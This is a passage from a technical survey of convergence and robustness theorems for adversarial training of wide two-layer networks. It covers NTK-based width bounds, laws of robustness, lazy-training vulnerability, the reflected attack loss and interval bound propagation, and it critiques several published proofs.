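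The printed condition also includes the terms n⁸ and (Rn/ε)^{24/11}. These appear to be too small, because the proof omits a factor of T when it sums the switching errors. The slip is harmless because the loss is an average over the training examples. The switching errors are therefore averaged too, and a bound that uses this doesn't depend on n. The term (R²/ε)²⁴ and the polynomial in d are then enough.

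Theorems for ordinary training also require such widths. Zhu's theorem has explicit constants, and for tanh it requires between 2.5 × 10¹⁵ and 5.4 × 10¹⁵ hidden units to fit 16 examples in 8 dimensions. For 32 examples in 16 dimensions, it requires at least 10¹⁶. Less than a millionth of this width would make the starting matrix behave well, and the rest keeps the matrix from drifting during training. The theorems don't show that these widths are necessary. Narrower networks may converge just as well, but the theorems don't explain why they would.

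### Attack loss on one side, worst-case loss on the other

Both theorems bound the trained network's *attack loss*, its loss under the attack used in training, by a reference network's *worst-case loss*, its loss under the worst allowed alteration.

For an attack that returns every input unchanged, the theorems show only that ordinary training reaches a low ordinary loss. They require the same width, step size and number of steps for this attack as for the strongest one.

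The difference comes from the fourth step of the derivation, because the attack chose its inputs against W_t rather than W*. Running the same attack on W* might miss some of these inputs, so a low attack loss for W* would not guarantee a low loss on them. Only the worst-case loss of W* covers all the inputs that the attack may produce during the run. The proof doesn't bound the loss of the trained weights on inputs that the attack didn't try.

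With an exact attack, the two kinds of loss coincide, and the theorems bound the worst-case loss of the trained network. If the attack comes within κ of the maximum on average, the bound on the worst-case loss rises by κ. The bound is useful only if κ is small, and near-linearity in W does not ensure that. In the four-unit network from the first section, where PGD from the original input stops at the wrong end, κ is 5. Gao and colleagues say that a stronger attack during training gives a stronger guarantee, and they leave open whether the guarantee extends to attacks other than the one used.

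The theorems also guarantee little unless some W* within the allowed distance has a low worst-case loss. Gao and colleagues need exponential width to obtain such a W* in one worked example, while Zhang and colleagues need only polynomial width for well-separated data, as the next section explains.

### Which weights the guarantee covers

A bound on the average attack loss over the run doesn't apply to the final weights, which may be worse than average. This is a small problem in practice, because training computes the attack loss at every step and one can keep the weights with the lowest loss. Choosing a step at random also works fairly well. Since the loss is never negative, at least half of the steps have an attack loss of no more than twice the average.

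Averaging the weights is safe only with an exact attack. In a linearised network, the worst-case loss is a maximum of convex functions and therefore convex in W, so the worst-case loss of the averaged weights is at most the average of the worst-case losses. This inequality is not guaranteed for a gradient attack, because the attack may find adversarial inputs for the averaged weights that it never found during training.

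Both theorems also assume frozen output weights, and Zhang and colleagues freeze the biases as well, whereas practical training updates all of them. Zhu's theorem allows trained output weights, which suggests that freezing them is mainly a convenience, but it covers only ordinary training.

Finally, the guarantees cover only a limited number of steps. With the logistic loss, the weights can grow without bound, as in the linear case, and could eventually leave the region where the network is nearly linear. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) gives conditions under which wide networks stay in this region when trained with classification losses.

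### Cheaper training steps

One training step on a wide network takes on the order of mnd operations, because it computes a d-dimensional inner product between each of the n altered inputs and each of the m weight vectors. Gao, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sublinear Adversarial Training Algorithm*, try to reduce this by computing only the units that are on. They replace ReLU with a shifted version that outputs z if z exceeds a threshold τ and zero otherwise. If τ is high enough, few units are on for any given input.

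To find those units without checking every unit, they store the weight vectors as points in a search tree. A new input x' defines a half-space, and the tree returns the points inside it, which are the units that are on. After the gradient step, the algorithm replaces the weight vectors that changed. Each step then takes m^{1−Θ(1/d)}·nd time, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove a convergence theorem much like that of Zhang and colleagues, with R²/ε² steps and the same mix of attack loss and worst-case loss.

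The search saves very little computation in high dimensions. It takes about m^{1−1/⌊d/2⌋} operations plus the number of units it returns. For d = 784 and a million hidden units, the first term is 3.5% smaller than m, ignoring constants that depend on d. The analysis also leaves out the attack's running time, which in practice can include dozens of gradient computations per training step.

A more serious problem is that the two halves of the analysis use different thresholds. The convergence proof assumes that τ is at most of order 1/m, while the count of active units uses τ = K/m^{3/5}, where K plays the role of R. At the start, the input to a unit is typically about 1.4/√m in size. A threshold of 1/m is far below that, so it leaves about half the units active.

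The larger threshold doesn't help either. Gao, Qin and colleagues bound the number of active units by 2m·exp(−K²/(4m^{1/5})), which is much smaller than m only if K² is well above m^{1/5}. But their convergence theorem requires a width of at least (K²/ε)^{300/29}, which keeps K² below about m^{0.1}. As m grows under this condition, the bound tends to 2m, twice the number of units in the network. The proofs as printed therefore do not establish both convergence and sublinear computation for the same network. A threshold somewhat above 1.4/√m would turn most units off, but the convergence proof would have to be redone.

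## How wide the network must be, and whether it can be robust near its starting weights

The regret bound compares the trained network with a reference network W* near the starting weights, so it is useful only if there is such a W* with low worst-case loss. Gao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both prove that one exists if the network is wide enough. Their proofs require extremely large widths, although a network needs only about two hidden units per example to be robust on the training set. The extra width is needed to keep W* near the random starting weights. Under one common scaling of those weights, no robust network exists nearby when the input dimension is large.

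### Two hidden units per example are enough

Suppose that all inputs have norm 1, that any two training inputs are at least D apart, and that D > 2ρ. For unit vectors, u·v = 1 − ‖u − v‖²/2, so inner products measure distance. If x' is an allowed alteration of x_i, then

- x_i·x' ≥ t₁, where t₁ = 1 − ρ²/2;
- x_j·x' ≤ t₀ for every other training input x_j, where t₀ = 1 − (D − ρ)²/2.

The gap t₁ − t₀ equals s/2, with s = D(D − 2ρ). Two ReLU units make a ramp across this gap:

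q(z) = (2/s) · [ σ(z − t₀) − σ(z − t₁) ].

The ramp is 0 up to t₀ and 1 from t₁ on. The network Σ_i y_i q(x_i·x) therefore outputs exactly y_i at every allowed alteration of x_i, so its worst-case loss is zero for any loss function that is zero when the output equals the label. The network has 2n hidden units, or 100,000 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

This network's weight vectors are copies of the training inputs, which look very different from random draws. But the near-initialisation theorems require a robust network whose hidden weights have barely moved from their random starting values.

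### An existence proof through kernels

Gao and colleagues look for W* in the space of functions that an infinitely wide network can reach by small weight changes. The neural tangent kernel defines this space:

K(x, x') = E_w[ (x·x') σ'(w·x) σ'(w·x') ], with w standard Gaussian.

The kernel K(x, x') is the expected inner product of the network's weight gradients at x and x'. Its reproducing kernel Hilbert space contains all weighted sums of functions K(x_t, ·) and their limits.

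1. Assume that some function in the space is within ε of the correct label at every allowed input.
2. Approximate it by an integral over random units, h(x) = ∫ (c(w)·x) σ'(w·x) dw. Let B be the largest ratio of ‖c(w)‖ to the Gaussian density at w.
3. Replace the integral with an average over the network's actual starting weights. The error at the worst input is at most of order B√(d/m).
4. Move each unit by at most B/(2√m), in the direction that c(w) prescribes. The linear part of the network then equals the average from step 3, and the nonlinear part is at most of order B²/√m.

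The weights move by at most R = B/2 in total, and a width of order R⁴/ε² is enough if R is large. R depends on the data, the attack and ε, and the general theorem doesn't bound it, so the required width may be large.

Gao and colleagues work out the case of the squared ReLU, σ(z) = max(z, 0)², and get a width of order ε^{−(d+1)}, up to a logarithm. The exponent arises because the sampling theorem they use here bounds the squared error averaged over the sphere, while an attacker picks the worst point. If the error has bounded slope and exceeds ε at some point, it exceeds ε/2 on a surrounding patch whose area is proportional to ε^{d−1}. Such a patch adds only about ε^{d+1} to the average squared error, so ruling it out requires a smaller average than that, which takes about 1/ε^{d+1} random units. For d = 784 and ε = 0.1, that is 10⁷⁸⁵ units.

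The change of measure may be avoidable, since the bound in step 3 already covers the worst input and has no such exponent. But the dimension also enters through the size of the function. To show that the space contains a robust classifier, Gao and colleagues use a theorem about functions with at least (d + 3)/2 bounded derivatives, or 394 for d = 784. The theorem's constant depends on d in an unspecified way. They describe such results as qualitative guidance and expect that the weights need to move less in practice.

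### Replacing the ramp with a polynomial

Zhang and colleagues avoid the exponential dependence on d by building W* explicitly. Their target is again a sum of bumps, Σ_i y_i q(x_i·x), but q is now a polynomial. The reason is a lemma from earlier work on ordinary training, which says that random on/off gates can reproduce a polynomial φ. For any unit vector w* there is a bounded function h with

E_{u,β}[ 1{u·x + β ≥ 0} · h(w*·u, β) ] ≈ φ(w*·x),

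where u and β are standard Gaussian. The bound on h grows with the degree and coefficients of φ. The construction then goes as follows.

The *polynomial* must be within ε/(3n) of 1 above t₁ and within ε/(3n) of 0 below t₀, so that the errors of all n bumps add up to at most ε/3. A narrower gap between t₀ and t₁ requires a higher degree. Zhang and colleagues achieve this accuracy with degree at most (24/s)·ln(48n/ε) and coefficients of order at most 2^{6·degree}/s.

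The construction divides the m hidden units into n blocks, one per training example. Each unit in block i contributes an amount proportional to h when it is on, and together these contributions reproduce y_i q(x_i·x). Changing only the last coordinate of a unit's weight vector is enough to produce its contribution, because that coordinate multiplies an input fixed at 1/2. No weight vector moves by more than R/m^{2/3}, where R is about n times the bound on h.

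The linearised network is now within 2ε/3 of the correct label at every allowed input. Switching units make the real network's output differ from this by an error of order R²/m^{1/6}. A large enough width brings that error below ε/3, so the real network is within ε of the correct label at every allowed input.

If the width exceeds some polynomial in d and (n/ε)^{1/s}, then with probability at least 1 − exp(−Ω(m^{1/3})), some W* in this neighbourhood has a worst-case loss of at most ε. The radius R is also a polynomial in (n/ε)^{1/s}. The exponent 1/s appears because the coefficients are exponential in the degree, which is proportional to log(n/ε)/s.

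Combined with the regret bound, this proves their main theorem, that the attack loss is at most ε at some step of adversarial training. The worst-case loss may still be larger than ε at that step.

### What the width comes to

For n = 50,000, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, the base term (n/ε)^{1/s} depends on the separation D as follows.

| Smallest distance D | s = D(D − 2ρ) | (n/ε)^{1/s} |
|---|---|---|
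| 1.22 | 1.37 | About 15,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 10¹⁹ |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 10⁹⁵ |
| 0.15 | 0.0075 | 10⁷⁶⁰ |

The width grows as a large power of this term. The coefficient bound alone is about (48n/ε)^{100/s}. Even at D = 1.22, the polynomial has degree up to 298 and the bound on its coefficients is about 10⁵³⁹. The regret proof needs a width of (R²/ε)²⁴, which then exceeds 10^{25,000}. The coefficient bound is much looser than it has to be, because by a classical theorem, a polynomial of degree 298 that stays between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1 has no coefficient above 10¹¹⁴. Even with this smaller bound, the required width is far larger than any network could have.

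The exponential remains even without an attack. At ρ = 0, s is D², so D = 0.3 still gives a base term of 10⁶³. Zhang and colleagues note that ordinary training needs only a width polynomial in 1/D, and they leave open whether adversarial training can match this for small ρ.

They argue that large separations between inputs are natural. Inputs drawn uniformly from the domain are about √(3/2) ≈ 1.22 apart when d is large. They put practical attack radii at 0.05 or less. For CIFAR-10, they plot the distance from each of 500 random training images to its nearest neighbour in the training set. They conclude that probably only a very small fraction of images have a neighbour that is too close, and suggest removing those images and counting them as errors.

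This supports D > 2ρ for most images, but a manageable width requires a much larger D. Even at D = 0.3, where the closest images are six attack radii apart, the base term is 10⁹⁵. D is also the minimum over all 1.25 billion pairs in the training set, so a single near-duplicate can determine it. A sample of 500 images has about a 60% chance of missing a problem that affects one image in a thousand. The definition even counts pairs with the same label, although they create no conflict for a robust classifier.

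### How much capacity robustness requires

Lower bounds show how far these widths exceed what is necessary. Gao and colleagues prove that if a class of classifiers can fit any labels on any n inputs more than 2ρ apart, and can keep each label at every point within ρ of its input, then the class has VC dimension at least about nd/2. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way.

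The proof places n/2 clusters far apart on a line. Each cluster has d points, displaced very slightly from its centre along the d coordinate axes. A hyperplane separates the positive points in each cluster from the negative ones, however the points are labelled. The displacements are tiny compared with ρ, so one ball of radius ρ can cover the cluster's positive points and another, on the other side of the hyperplane, can cover its negative points, which makes n balls in total. A class that can fit every labelling of n separate balls can therefore fit every labelling of the nd/2 points.

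A network of fixed depth with p parameters has a VC dimension of at most order p log p. Robustly fitting arbitrary labels therefore requires almost nd parameters, or almost n hidden units in a two-layer network. Ordinary fitting needs fewer parameters, since a four-layer network with order n parameters can fit any labels on n inputs. The theorem applies to a class of networks that must be able to robustly fit every dataset, so a particular dataset may need a far smaller network, and sometimes a single linear classifier is enough.

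Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a related bound for random data. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of output change to input change. If the output at x equals its label ±1, no ℓ2 alteration smaller than 1/L can change its sign. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- p parameters of at most polynomial size describe the class, and the output changes at a bounded rate with the parameters;
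- the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that a function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its mean by t or more with probability at most 2exp(−dt²/(2cL²)) for some constant c;
- the labels are noisy, with average variance σ² > 0 given the input.

With high probability, every function in the class whose training mean squared error is at least ε below σ² has L of at least order (ε/σ)√(nd/p), up to logarithmic factors. A smooth fit, with L of order 1, therefore needs about nd parameters.

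The argument is short when the labels are random ±1 and the fit must be exact. For a fixed L-Lipschitz function f, isoperimetry implies that at least one of the events f(x) = 1 and f(x) = −1 has probability at most about exp(−d/L²). The function therefore fits all n examples with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). A class with p parameters contains roughly e^p distinguishable functions, up to logarithms in the exponent, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². This bound is nearly the best possible, because a sum of n bumps, one around each training input, fits the labels with about n(d + 1) parameters and a constant L.

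Bubeck and Sellke compare this with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, where robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. If d is an effective dimension between 15 and 150 instead of the 784 pixels, nd is between 1 and 10 million. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they estimate that robustness needs 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, while robustly trained networks at the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹. They call the comparison highly speculative. The theorem concerns ℓ2 smoothness and training error, while the experiments measure accuracy on test images under ℓ∞ perturbations, and the result depends heavily on the chosen dimension.

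Bubeck and Sellke show that the limit on parameter size is necessary for three-layer networks. For two layers, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured that L is at least of order √(n/m) however large the weights are. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proves this up to a logarithmic factor for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations. Unbounded weights rule out counting parameter settings, so Shmalo counts functions instead. In a ReLU network, kinks on different hyperplanes cannot cancel each other, so each kink changes the slope by at most 2L. The bound implies that a two-layer network with these activations needs about n hidden units, up to a logarithmic factor, to fit noisy labels with constant L. Shmalo also constructs a network that does this with 2n units for well-separated inputs in high dimension. The conjecture remains open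 for smooth activations such as softplus.

Isoperimetry matters more. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) points out that assuming it improves on a general bound for bounded functions only while L is below √(d/c). *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the assumption and obtains a lower bound on L of order n^{1/d} for any bounded data. For MNIST, n^{1/d} is 1.014, so this bound gives almost no information. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) obtains a bound of the same order starting from errors on new data.

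Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, shows that the original law holds for inputs with heavier, exponential tails as long as p times a logarithmic factor is at most about 61n. When d is large, this limit is far below nd parameters. Beyond it, the number of parameters that the theorem requires for a smooth fit falls from about nd to about n√d. Peter also constructs data for which the bound actually weakens in very large classes.

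None of these bounds comes close to the widths in the existence proofs. They also don't apply directly to worst-case training loss, because a network can be steep far from the data and still resist every allowed attack on its training inputs.

### Lazily trained networks that one step can fool

*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) proves a result that seems to contradict the existence theorems. It uses the same 1/√m scaling, Gaussian starting weights and unit-norm inputs as Gao and colleagues, but with ReLU units that do not start in pairs. The paper calls such a network lazily trained if no w_r has moved by more than C/√m, where C is a constant. For any fixed input, with high probability over the starting weights, a single gradient step of length order 1/√d from that input changes the sign of the output for every lazily trained network.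 The theorem holds however training found the weights, so it covers adversarial training too. For any data distribution on the unit sphere, all these networks have a robust test error of at least 90% at a radius of order 1/√d, up to logarithms.

The proof shows that the one-step attack on random networks still works after the weights move slightly. Moving each of the m units by C/√m changes the output by at most C, and changes the input gradient by much less than that gradient's length, because only about √m of the units can switch on or off at a given input.

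The theorem requires a width between d^{2.4} and exp(d^{0.24}), up to constants. If the constants are 1, this range is empty for d below about 3 million. At d = 784, the lower limit is about 9 million and the upper limit is about 140.

Experiments suggest that the conclusion holds much more widely. Wang and colleagues trained networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using images resized to between 25 and 784 pixels. All had test error below 1%, and the smallest gradient step that flipped a prediction shrank like 1/√d. They then trained networks against PGD, pulling the weights back into the neighbourhood after each step. With m = 1,000 and C = 10, robust accuracy dropped sharply at a perturbation radius of about 5/√d and was zero slightly above it. At d = 784 and a fixed perturbation radius of 0.2, networks became fully resistant to PGD once each unit's weights could move slightly more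 than 25/√m.

### Comparing the theorems

The conflict with the existence proofs arises from the random function that the network computes before training. For example, suppose the label of x is the sign of v·x for some unit vector v, and |v·x| is at least γ for all the data. Moving each w_r by a_r C v/√m adds about C(v·x)/2 to the output, because about half the units are on.

If the units start in pairs that cancel, as in Gao and colleagues' construction, the learned term is almost the whole output. The output then has the correct sign under every attack of radius somewhat below γ, whatever the dimension. Without pairing, the output also includes the starting function, which an attacker can shift by about ρ√(d/2). The learned term outweighs this shift only if C is at least of order ρ√d. In the experiments, the ratio of ρ√d to C is 0.5 and 0.22 at the two thresholds, which is roughly consistent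 with this condition.

The example shows that the comparison depends on the pairing, so Wang and colleagues' theorem does not refute Gao and colleagues' assumption that a robust function exists. Wang and colleagues suggest that the assumption may be false, but they list the pairing among "potentially unimportant" differences.

Zhang and colleagues use smaller output weights instead of pairing the units. If their network is rescaled so that the hidden weights start as standard Gaussians, each unit may move by up to R/m^{1/6}. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, this makes C equal to Rm^{1/3}, which grows with the width. The table uses this scaling for all three theorems.

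| | Wang and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at the start | Order 1 | Exactly zero | Order m^{−1/3} |
| Input gradient at the start | Order √d | Exactly zero | Order √d/m^{1/3} |
| Movement of each unit | C/√m, with C constant | R/√m, with R possibly exponential in d | R/m^{1/6} |
| ℓ2 attack radius | Order 1/√d | Any, if allowed sets with different labels don't touch | Below D/2 |
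| Data | Any on the unit sphere | Unit sphere, with a robust function in the kernel space | Unit sphere, last coordinate 1/2, inputs at least D apart |
| Conclusion | Robust test error of at least 90% | A nearby network has low worst-case training loss | A nearby network has low worst-case training loss |

The neighbourhood in which Wang and colleagues find only vulnerable networks is tiny on Zhang and colleagues' scale. Every network in it has outputs of order m^{−1/3}, so none can fit labels of ±1. The two theorems therefore concern different networks, so they do not contradict each other. The one-step attack works on any input chosen before the random weights are drawn, including training inputs, so the difference between training and test error does not explain why the theorems are compatible.

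Neither existence proof covers the standard scaling with independent units, where the starting function is neither cancelled nor small. In that case, robustness at a fixed radius requires each unit to move further from its starting weights as the dimension grows. The problem is mild for small images. The 5/√d threshold is 0.18 at d = 784, well above the radius of 0.05 that Zhang and colleagues consider typical. Extrapolated to 224 × 224 colour images, the threshold is 0.013, which is below that radius.

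It is also unclear whether near-initialisation networks of realistic width can be robust once the starting function is removed. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari and colleagues, 2023) gives an encouraging result. As Peter summarises it, models that train only the output weights on random features stay non-robust at any size, whereas neural tangent kernel models with even activations, σ(−z) = σ(z), satisfy the law of robustness once they have about nd parameters, or about n hidden units in a two-layer network. But the result uses its own measure of sensitivity rather than the worst-case loss.

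## Guarantees against the worst attack, not only the attack used in training

The theorems for wide networks bound the loss only on the inputs that the attack finds. Turning this into a bound on the worst-case loss requires an attack that comes close to the worst allowed input, and for general ReLU networks no efficient method can always do that unless P = NP. Mianjy and Arora analyse the attack and training loops together in an easier setting, with leaky ReLU units, ℓ2 attacks and linearly separable data. Other researchers drop the attack and either train on a computable upper bound on the worst-case loss or restrict the network so that a convex solver can handle the whole min-max problem.

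### The reflected loss

Let z = y f(x') be the signed score of an altered input. The attacker succeeds when z is negative, so the natural target is the 0/1 loss, which is 1 for negative z and 0 otherwise. Ordinary adversarial training uses the logistic loss ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^{−z}) instead. Divided by log 2, this is an upper bound on the 0/1 loss, and raising an upper bound does not necessarily raise the quantity below it. Mianjy and Arora therefore make the attack maximise the reflected loss

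ℓ₋(z) = −ℓ(−z) = −log(1 + e^z).

The graph of the inner loop's loss is the logistic loss curve rotated by 180 degrees about the origin. This loss is always negative, so it is a lower bound on the 0/1 loss. The outer loop still uses the ordinary logistic loss.

With two classes, both losses have the same worst input because both decrease as z increases, but their slopes differ. At z = 10, where the network is confidently correct, the slope is about −0.00005 for the logistic loss and almost −1 for the reflected loss. An attack whose steps are proportional to the gradient therefore barely moves under the logistic loss, while under the reflected loss it slows down only once the network misclassifies the input. The reflected loss is also concave in z. For a linear classifier, this makes it concave in the input, as standard convergence proofs for gradient ascent require.

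Mianjy and Arora's experiments fit this explanation. They trained networks with 100 hidden ReLU units to tell handwritten zeros from ones and attacked them on 2,115 test images. The table shows the robust test error after ordinary training, as measured by each attack.

| Attack | Logistic loss | Reflected loss |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ℓ∞ radius 0.1 | 23.6% | 23.6% |
| Repeated sign steps, ℓ∞ radius 0.1 | 28.6% | 28.6% |
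| PGD, ℓ∞ radius 0.1 | 3.3% | 28.6% |
| PGD, ℓ2 radius 2 | 0.3% | 25.6% |

Both losses give the gradient the same sign, so reflection doesn't change attacks that take sign steps. But reflection makes the ℓ∞ version of PGD here as strong as repeated sign steps, so that version apparently steps along the gradient itself.

Reflection mattered less during training. Networks trained against ordinary ℓ2 PGD had a robust error of 3.4% under the reflected ℓ2 attack, compared with 0.8% for networks trained against the reflected attack. Mianjy and Arora conclude that adversarial training can succeed without a strong attack. One possible reason is that scores are close to zero early in training, where the two losses have the same slope. On CIFAR-10, with a deep residual network, a training radius of 8/255 and 16 attack steps, robust accuracy was 48.9% without reflection and 48.8% with it.

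With more than two classes, the attacker also has to choose which wrong class to target. Mianjy and Arora use the most likely one, but show that this can fail even for a linear classifier. Suppose the three class scores are 2x₁, x₁ and 10x₂, the input is (1, 0) and the radius is 0.3. The second class is the most likely wrong answer, but its score stays below the first's everywhere within the radius. Moving to (1, 0.3) gives scores of 2, 1 and 3, so the classifier wrongly predicts the third class.

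### What PGD is guaranteed to find

The attack theorem covers only alterations that fool the network by at least some amount β, measured after dividing all the hidden weights by their total norm ‖W‖. This normalisation divides every score by ‖W‖ and changes no prediction. Mianjy and Arora call an allowed input β-effective if its signed score in the normalised network is −β or lower.

Let p(z) = 1/(1 + e^z), the probability that the logistic model assigns to the wrong label. It is above 1/2 exactly when the network misclassifies the input, and it is also the size of the logistic loss's slope. Let the output weights be ±κ and let s be the leaky ReLU's slope for negative inputs. Suppose that β ≥ 2ρ(1 − s)κ√m, that some allowed input x* is β-effective, and that the attack's step size α is at most 1/(κ²m‖W‖²). Then K steps of PGD on the reflected loss, starting at the original input, find an x'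 with

p(y f(x*)) ≤ 2p(y f(x')) + 4ρ²/(αK).

The left-hand side is at least 1/2, so once K is large, p at x' is at least about 1/4 and the signed score is at most log 3 ≈ 1.1. Even if PGD does not make the network misclassify x', the network's confidence in the correct label is low enough that the next training step has a substantial gradient.

The proof applies the distance argument from the regret bound to inputs instead of weights. At each PGD step, it replaces the network with a linear function that has the same gradient at the current input. The reflected loss of a linear function is concave, so the distance argument bounds the average loss along the path.

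The linear function gives x* a slightly different score from the real network, because some units switch on or off between the current input and x*. A unit that switches contributes an error of at most (1 − s)κ times its weight norm times the distance between the two inputs. The errors add up to at most ρ(1 − s)κ√m‖W‖. The condition on β keeps this below half the size of x*'s score, so x* still fools the linear function. (The printed proof takes the distance between the two inputs to be at most ρ, although two points in the ball can be 2ρ apart. The theorem survives, because PGD starts within ρ of x* and the distance cannot grow until the attack has found a good enough input.)

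### The outer loop as a Perceptron

The outer argument closely follows the Perceptron proof for linear classifiers. It assumes that inputs have norm at most R and that some unit vector v satisfies y v·x ≥ γ for every example, with γ > ρ. Each training step uses one fresh example.

Combine m copies of v into a single reference direction V, in which unit r has weights sign(a_r)v/√m, so that V has total norm 1. If p_t is the value of p at the altered input in step t, then

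- each update raises W·V by at least η·p_t·sκ√m(γ − ρ);
- each update raises ‖W‖² by at most 3η, provided η ≤ 1/(mκ²(R + ρ)²).

The leaky slope matters for the first bound. Every unit responds to every input with a slope of at least s, so every unit moves towards its part of V. An ordinary ReLU unit that is off would not move at all. Since W·V cannot exceed ‖W‖, the two bounds limit the sum of the p_t. For small starting weights and the largest allowed step size, the average of p_t is at most about

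√3 · (R + ρ) / ( s(γ − ρ)√T ).

The width and the size of the output weights cancel. The argument also does not require the weights to stay near their starting values, unlike the theorems of Gao and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues. It works for any attack within the radius, including one that leaves the input unchanged.

### The combined theorem and its cost

If a new example has a β-effective alteration, the attack theorem says that p at the input PGD finds cannot be small. The outer argument says that p is small on average at some step. Together they show that, at some training step, the probability that a new example has a β-effective alteration is at most 2ε, on average over the random training examples. With starting weights of norm at most ω, this takes at most

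T = 64(R + ρ)²(1 + ωγsκ√m·ε) / ( (γ − ρ)²s²ε² )

steps. The attack also needs K ≥ 8ρ²/(αε) steps on each example. The theorem holds for any width and any bounded initialisation, and because training uses fresh examples, it is already a statement about new data.

When s = 1, the network is linear, β can be zero, and the guarantee covers every attack within the radius. With κ = 1/√m and ω = 1/γ, training takes at most 128(R + ρ)²/((γ − ρ)²ε²) steps. For R = 1, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, this bound is about 5.6 million steps at ρ = 0.05 and 1.3 million at ρ = 0. In both cases, the error is guaranteed to be at most 2ε, or 20%.

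The inner loop needs far more steps in the worst case, because its step size has to shrink as the weights grow. If ‖W‖² grows as fast as the proof allows, the last attacks at ρ = 0.05 need about 3 million steps each, and the whole run needs about 9 trillion. In general, Mianjy and Arora's worst-case total is of order (γ − ρ)^{−4}ε^{−5}. A linear classifier does not need this search, since its worst attack has a formula. For a leaky network, smaller slopes also slow training, and s = 0.1 multiplies the leading term in the number of training steps by 100.

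### Which attacks the guarantee covers

The theorem gives no robustness guarantee for the slopes that people usually choose. This is an inference from the theorem's conditions, and Mianjy and Arora do not state it.

The input gradient of the normalised network is a sum of terms a_r σ'(w_r·x) w_r, so its length is at most κ Σ‖w_r‖. The weight norms satisfy Σ‖w_r‖² = 1, so their sum is at most √m. An attacker with radius ρ can therefore lower a score by at most ρκ√m. But a β-effective alteration needs a score of −β or lower, with

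β ≥ 2(1 − s) · ρκ√m.

If s is below 1/2, then 2(1 − s) is above 1, and no attack can lower an example's score from a positive value to −β. The quantity that the theorem bounds can then count only examples that the network already misclassifies without an attack, so it is at most the ordinary test error. A network that is accurate on clean inputs but fails on all of them under attack would therefore satisfy the theorem's conclusion.

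For example, a network with m = 100 hidden units and κ = 0.1 has κ√m = 1. If s = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, the smallest β that the theorem allows is 0.09, but no attack can lower a score by more than 0.05.

Mianjy and Arora also prove a corollary for any β > 0 by shrinking the output weights. Shrinking them does not help, because it shrinks all the scores by the same factor. In the example, reducing κ tenfold lowers the smallest β to 0.009, but it also lowers the greatest possible damage to 0.005.

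For s above 1/2, the guarantee covers some real attacks. A correctly classified example can count if its normalised score is at most (2s − 1)ρκ√m. This is half of the range in which an attack could succeed at s = 0.75, and the whole range at s = 1. Typical leaky slopes are much smaller, often 0.01. Mianjy and Arora acknowledge that β = 0 is out of reach except in the linear case. They explain that if the best attack only just flips the sign, PGD may take arbitrarily long to find it.

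The outer argument does not have this weakness. If the attack always returned the worst input, p would be at least 1/2 on every example open to attack, so if p averaged ε, the robust test error would be at most 2ε. This bound holds for any positive slope and any width. However, no attack yet has a strong enough guarantee for networks that are far from linear.

### Training on an upper bound

Interval bound propagation (IBP) avoids the search for a worst input. It calculates a range for each hidden unit over all allowed inputs and combines the ranges as if every unit could be at its worst at the same time. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the input to unit r lies between w_r·x − ρ‖w_r‖₁ and w_r·x + ρ‖w_r‖₁. A lower bound on the signed score is therefore

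u(x) = Σ_{y a_r > 0} |a_r| σ(w_r·x − ρ‖w_r‖₁) − Σ_{y a_r < 0} |a_r| σ(w_r·x + ρ‖w_r‖₁).

The logistic loss at u(x) is never lower than the worst-case loss, so training can minimise this upper bound directly. If u(x) is positive, no allowed alteration can change the predicted label, so the network is certified on that example.

The bound can be very loose, because different units may reach their worst values at different inputs. Take f(x) = σ(x + 2) − σ(x + 1) with label +1, original input 0 and ρ = 1. The score is 1 for every allowed x, so no attack can change it. IBP subtracts the second unit's highest value, 2, from the first unit's lowest value, 1, and gets a lower bound of −1.

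In a random network with m hidden units, the IBP gap grows like √m, while the effect of FGSM doesn't grow with width. This is because the effects of different units mostly cancel in the real network, whereas IBP adds up their absolute values. With 28 × 28 images, 10,000 hidden units, standard Gaussian hidden weights and output weights of ±1/√m, a radius of 0.01 lowers the IBP bound by about 313 on average. To first order, an FGSM step of the same radius changes the real score by only about 4.

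Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that training on this bound can still succeed. They study a two-layer ReLU network that starts with the random weights just described, and they train only the hidden weights, using gradient flow. Every pixel must lie between ρ and 1, and no allowed version of one training input may be parallel to an allowed version of another. If ρ is small enough and the network is wide enough, then with high probability IBP certifies every training example at some point during training. The true worst-case training error is then also zero. None of the theorems covered so far about gradient attacks on ReLU networks establishes this.

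The proof adapts an argument for ordinary training from *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Zhai and colleagues, 2019). It tracks the n × n matrix of inner products between the gradients of the bounds u(x_i) with respect to the weights. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix's expected value at the start of training. While the weights stay close to their starting values, the matrix's smallest eigenvalue stays above λ/2, and the total IBP loss falls at a rate of at least (λ/2) Σ p_i², where p_i is now the value of p at u(x_i). An uncertified example has p_i ≥ 1/2, so the loss falls at a rate of at least λ/8 while any example remains uncertified. IBP therefore certifies every example within a training time of 8/λ times the starting loss.

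Wang and colleagues make the stronger claim that the loss falls exponentially, but their proof replaces p_i² with the larger number p_i, which reverses the inequality. With the logistic loss and a fixed matrix, a small loss can fall only about as fast as 1/t. The shorter argument above avoids replacing p_i² and still leads to zero certified error.

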